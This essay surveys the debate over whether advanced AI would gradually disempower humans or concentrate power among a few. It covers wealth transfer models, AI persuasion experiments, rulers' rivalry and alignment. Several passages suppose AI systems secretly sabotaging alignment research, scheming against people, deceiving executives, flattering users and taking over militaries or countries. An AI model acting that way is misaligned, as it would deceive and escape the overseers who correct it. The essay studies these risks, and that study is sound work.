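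Another possible cause is a gradual transfer of wealth from human owners to AI systems. Millidge argues that if owners capture 99% of new value in each round of growth and AI systems keep the rest, the owners' share shrinks geometrically. In the simplest version, where humans lose 1% of their share each round and get none of it back, their share falls below half after 69 rounds. If a tax returned a tenth of AI-held capital to humans every round, the AI share would level off at about 9%. Human owners would then depend on the state to keep collecting the tax.

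Such a leak could begin with a sensible business decision. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and make contracts, so that the law could trace and punish harmful actions by AI. An owner might take all the company's assets as dividends, but Arbel and colleagues note that an owner could also rationally pay the AI managers a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. In response to the worry about gradual disempowerment, they point out that governments could tax these companies and that humans could still vote to restrict them. This assumes that voting would remain effective, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

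People could also keep legal ownership of wealth without controlling how it is used. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. If AI systems managed such a trust under instructions that no living person could change, its wealth would still legally belong to humans, but none of them would decide how to use it. Measuring who owns the economy would not reveal this loss of control.

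Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting a small rent forever. A rent of just 1% of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's would be ten times today's output. He expects the danger to come later, once growth makes land or energy scarce again. Others might then see it as selfish for a few people to live on an acre that could support millions of virtual minds. Even rich humans would need political protection to keep their land.

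### Whether money gives humans control of culture

Davidson expects AI to produce most of what people read and watch, but he thinks humans will still steer culture because they will have the money to choose what to buy. He expects some people to fall for addictive or manipulative material, but argues that they will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who are doing well.

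Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture. What people want depends partly on what they read, watch and hear from others. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of individual freedom, which many Westerners see as central to a good life but many earlier cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. If AI systems produced most of culture, they could shape the tastes of the buyers who were supposed to keep them in check. Kulveit also argued that people with almost no money can influence the very rich. For example, he thinks Elon Musk's views are affected by anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan for small payments.

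Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing this culture. Duvenaud doubted that this would help much, since shareholders already profit from companies that compete to make the most effective clickbait. Owners may want the profits but not the cultural effects, and may be as exposed to those effects as anyone else.

Experiments on persuasion test whether AI can change what people think, which is one part of this dispute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

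AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

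Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, but these experiments did not test years of daily contact with the same AI system.

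In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI was also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Of the seven models they tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. If such differences persist, a campaign's success could depend partly on which company's model it can use.

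These results are more direct evidence that AI could concentrate power than that it could disempower elites, because the AI systems argued for positions that humans had given them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen governments and companies that can afford the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

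Neither experiment tested whether AI can steer the people who own it. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were online volunteers talking to strangers, with little at stake. An executive deciding whether to give up control of a company would have more to lose and could ask several advisers. Knowing more about the issue gave participants only limited protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) indicate that training may help.

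Owners might have more trouble with false information than with persuasion itself. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). An owner who relied on AI for investment advice, news and warnings about the AI itself would need an independent way to check them.

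## Would rulers keep control, and which outcome is more likely?

Owners rely on the state to protect their property, so the dispute about owners raises the question of whether rulers would keep control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why the people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be displaced if their AI systems obeyed them. He expects only a few states, mainly the United States and China, and a few companies to matter. By his count, dozens of people control them.

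Davidson agrees that citizens could lose their leverage over the state, but he calls this gradual power concentration because officials would keep their formal authority. He thinks officials would lose power only if they competed so hard, or let their culture drift so far, that they acted against their own interests. A truthful superintelligent assistant would warn them, and a group that small should be able to reach a deal. Even in the worst case, he suggests, leaders could wait in a bunker, or as digital copies of their brains, while their AI systems fought for economic or military advantage. The leaders would then control whatever the systems had won, provided the systems handed it over.

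### Whose orders would government AI follow?

Jan Kulveit replied that dozens of people don't really control a state or a large corporation. He argues that the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than they direct it, and he expects organisations to build AI systems that serve the organisation too. If the US government's AI serves the government as an institution, he says, officials will end up approving whatever it proposes, and no human will have real power. If it serves the president personally, he says, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

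If a president took personal control of an institution's AI, that would be power concentration. If no one kept control of it, that would be gradual disempowerment. Kulveit's argument therefore requires people to be strong enough to stop the president from taking control, but too weak to keep control themselves. That could happen if the fight over the president's control came early, while officials and citizens still had leverage, and the institution stopped depending on them later.

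Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Such an AI might do that, but a state can protect people well without giving them any say, leaving them safe but relatively disempowered.

David Duvenaud described to Wiblin how elected politicians might reach this point. They would rely more and more on AI advice until they simply passed it on. Because the advice would be good, voters might at first feel better represented. Candidates would promise to keep humans in charge, but competition would leave them no workable way to do it, and electing a different party would change little. This is a plausible account of how leaders lose freedom to act, but a less convincing one of how they lose power altogether, since markets, allies and rivals already constrain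 every government. As with a company board, it matters what would happen if they overruled the advice.

Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies that show how an organisation could acquire aims of its own. Each company would need a secure digital certificate to act legally. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AI systems. Companies that gave power to systems with conflicting goals would waste their resources and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to pursue coherent goals, mostly those of their top AI managers. A human could therefore own a company that pursued its AI manager's goals. Whether the owner kept control would depend largely on whether they could take the certificate back.

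### The example of kings

Kulveit extends his example of taxes collected in the king's name to the whole British government, to show that formal power can become empty. Duvenaud makes the same point about monarchs who once had absolute power and became figureheads.

A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings lost their power largely through violence. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. His son Charles II regained the throne by accepting more restrictions. James II also defied Parliament, and his opponents replaced him with a king who gave up most royal powers. After the American and French revolutions, British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked, having seen what happened to those who refused. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others surrendering, which is closer to the familiar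 idea of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

Another reader doubted that medieval kings had been so powerful. Their lords accepted a king because the crown settled disputes among them, and they could remove one who became too unpopular. When later kings gained the absolute power that kings had always claimed, the lords lost their old reason for accepting them.

The first reader also mentioned a gentler possibility, that rulers might be persuaded to hand over power. Most of the best writers were commoners, and many argued for giving the people more power. Kings and aristocrats read them, and some were sincerely persuaded. AI systems that produced the most engaging writing might persuade rulers in the same way. But the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire partly because no one who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. With AI, good writing would be plentiful, so supporters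 of human control might compete well even if they paid for only 1% of it.

In all these cases, power passed to other people who wanted it and had the leverage to take it. The history of monarchy is good evidence that a title doesn't protect its holder, but it doesn't show how rulers would lose power to AI systems that weren't trying to take it.

### Rivalry between rulers

David Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks rulers could lose control even if they understood the danger. A ruler might accept a deal that offered a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI system would take over. The more rulers accept such deals, the harder it is to refuse, because one who refuses may lose to the others long before the hundred years are up. Restraint could leave everyone better off, but there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains. For example, two countries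 that wanted to limit military AI would have to decide whether to preserve the stronger one's lead. Krueger sees the current AI race as evidence that short-term incentives are already outweighing long-term ones.

Davidson thinks rulers would probably face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating once but both do better over time if they cooperate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each ruler gets 3 points a year if both show restraint and 1 point a year if both race. A ruler who breaks the agreement gets 5 points that year, but both race forever after. A ruler then does at least as well by keeping the agreement if they value next year at least half as much as this year.

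The result changes if cheating might win the race for good. Suppose it has a probability q of securing 5 points every year, and otherwise leads to endless racing. For a very patient ruler, restraint pays only if

3 ≥ 5q + (1 − q)

which means that q can be at most one half. Fear that the rival would cheat first would lower this limit. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest when no one can gain a permanent lead, and rapid progress in AI could make such a lead easier to gain.

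The rulers would also need to know whether the other side was cheating. Davidson himself says that one country's AI might have to inspect all the code and training data of another country's AI before trusting it to honour a commitment. The second country would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI would pass its secrets home. It would want to inspect that AI first, and the first country would then have the same fear.

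In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it would be enough. People can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. Rulers can cause their own downfall by mistake, as when the emperors of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary lost their thrones because of the First World War, but there too other humans replaced them.

He also doubts whether ordinary people would have access to good advice. A government might refuse to let citizens use AI to organise against it, while keeping fully obedient systems for itself. That would leave the rulers with the best advisers, which is a reason to expect power concentration.

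### How much misalignment the argument needs

Davidson believes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. In a weak sense, an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks humans could lose control to such systems. In a strong sense, an aligned system does what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. Kulveit agrees with Davidson about strongly aligned systems, but this is a small concession, since such a system would hardly take away humanity's influence against humanity's wishes.

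The disagreement is also substantive. Davidson said that even weak alignment would make him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, if the systems resolved conflicts about as well as a fairly competent person.

Krueger thinks the argument requires so little misalignment that this requirement hardly weakens it. He doesn't consider current systems aligned. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system's goals emerge from its training, instructions and memories in ways that no human fully controls. Krueger worries most that if safer systems are much less capable, competitors may deploy unsafe ones even after researchers have learned how to build safe ones. He also fears that some people will knowingly build power-seeking AI and hand power to it.

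Davidson replies that a middling level of alignment might not last. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans, could work on alignment for years while people slowly lost influence. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, each generation could improve the alignment of the next. If they secretly sabotaged the research, the danger would be a takeover by power-seeking AI. He also allows for a third case, in which the systems neither sabotage the research nor care enough to help it succeed. Companies might also learn how to make AI truthful and choose not to.

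A critic in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* also expects power to concentrate among humans if three conditions hold. AI systems must not lie egregiously to their makers, they must not gain strong property rights before people can trust them, and there must be no global war that threatens to destroy humanity. Owners and politicians could then see what their systems were doing and change course. The critic wasn't certain the first condition would hold, and saw perhaps a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing humans would scheme against them.

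One of the paper's authors replied that people could lose a lot of influence without any of these conditions fully breaking down. AI systems could make most important decisions without having legal rights. Many chief executives already don't understand most of what happens in their companies, and a chief executive who noticed a harmful practice could stop it at their own firm but not across the industry. The critic answered that shareholders would still receive the profits, and asked for a concrete story in which they lose them. That request is fair, because competition more easily explains why companies might do things that no one wants than why none of their owners would stay rich and powerful.

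### Davidson's strongest version of the thesis

Davidson tried to write such a story himself. It begins with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and people who use them gain an advantage over people who don't.

People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, or that humanity should give way to them, a view called successionism. Others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies sell less of the truthful kind. A cautious minority invests its money and keeps some control, but it has to use the same misaligned systems, and its share shrinks. Eventually anyone who wants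 to compete must deploy AI that takes more than 99% of the value for its own purposes.

The elite fail to stop this because there are hundreds of them, divided by old grievances and unable to verify one another's promises. They also have little personal reason to act, because they won't die and humanity mostly loses the chance to use the rest of the universe for something people value.

Davidson then tried to retell the story assuming the alignment problem is solved. In this version, companies avoid truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and in time they deceive even their own executives. People who still want the truth can build AI that shares their values, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and would be outvoted on how to use the rest.

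He found both stories coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. He also expects power to be in fewer hands than the first story assumes, which would make agreement easier. In the second story, AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful systems for their own use.

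One of the paper's authors replied that older people usually lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the culture. This weakens the point about long lives for most people, but it applies less well to rulers and owners, some of whom keep power into old age.

### What the likelihood estimates measure

Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each about ten times more likely than all humans losing power despite alignment being solved. He wrote his notes after a couple of days with the paper and called them very rough. The ratio leaves out worlds with mildly misaligned AI that doesn't seek power, where he finds the thesis most distinctive, so his estimate for gradual disempowerment as a whole should be higher than the ratio suggests.

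Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether slowly or in a sudden takeover, so his estimate doesn't directly contradict Davidson. Duvenaud also counts it as doom if competition replaces humanity with a lively civilisation of other beings. If he thought such a future was good, he would lower his estimate to 5% or 10%, roughly the chance he gives to a single stable power that gets its values mostly wrong.

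Davidson expects a small number of rulers who can reach agreements, whereas Duvenaud expects competition to continue at the highest level and eventually favour whatever grows fastest. No one has good evidence about who is right. But the arguments for concentration need fewer assumptions, because a small group can gain power through incentives that already exist. For gradual disempowerment to be complete, something must also defeat that group.

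Some outcomes would avoid both dangers. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their incomes would then not depend on a new state decision each year. He also thinks personal AI delegates could solve many oversight problems. He adds that it might be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Such a handover could give people more of what they want, but they would still have to judge whether the AI deserved their trust before the handover became irreversible.

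Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand a slow process better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. Duvenaud wants better institutions before it becomes obvious that humans have little left to contribute, since by then people may have lost the power to demand those institutions. He agrees that research on sudden loss of control is badly underfunded. He considers work on gradual disempowerment even more neglected, but also much harder to make progress on.

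### Concentration first, loss of control later

One outcome could also follow the other. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of power. Once much of the military is automated and people have less connection to the state, a coup becomes easier, or some new kind of cartel might take over. If humans led the coup or cartel, gradual disempowerment would have ended in power concentration.

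The winners might resemble the oligarchs in Rose Hadshar's scenario for 80,000 Hours. Whether they could keep power would depend partly on how many rivals they had. A single group ruling the world, like a single AI project, would have no competitor to force it into a handover, and it could refuse Krueger's hundred-year deal. The main threat to it would be the AI itself, particularly if the group had silenced everyone who might have noticed a mistake. Duvenaud points out that political leaders already choose bad advisers regularly.

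A few rival groups would be in a weaker position. Each might have removed the courts, journalists and officials who could challenge its decisions, while still fearing that the others would pull ahead. They would be few enough to negotiate, which is the advantage Davidson describes, but they would also be unable to stop competing, which is the problem Krueger describes. If one group gained an edge by letting AI command its armed forces without human approval, the others would have to decide quickly whether to do the same.
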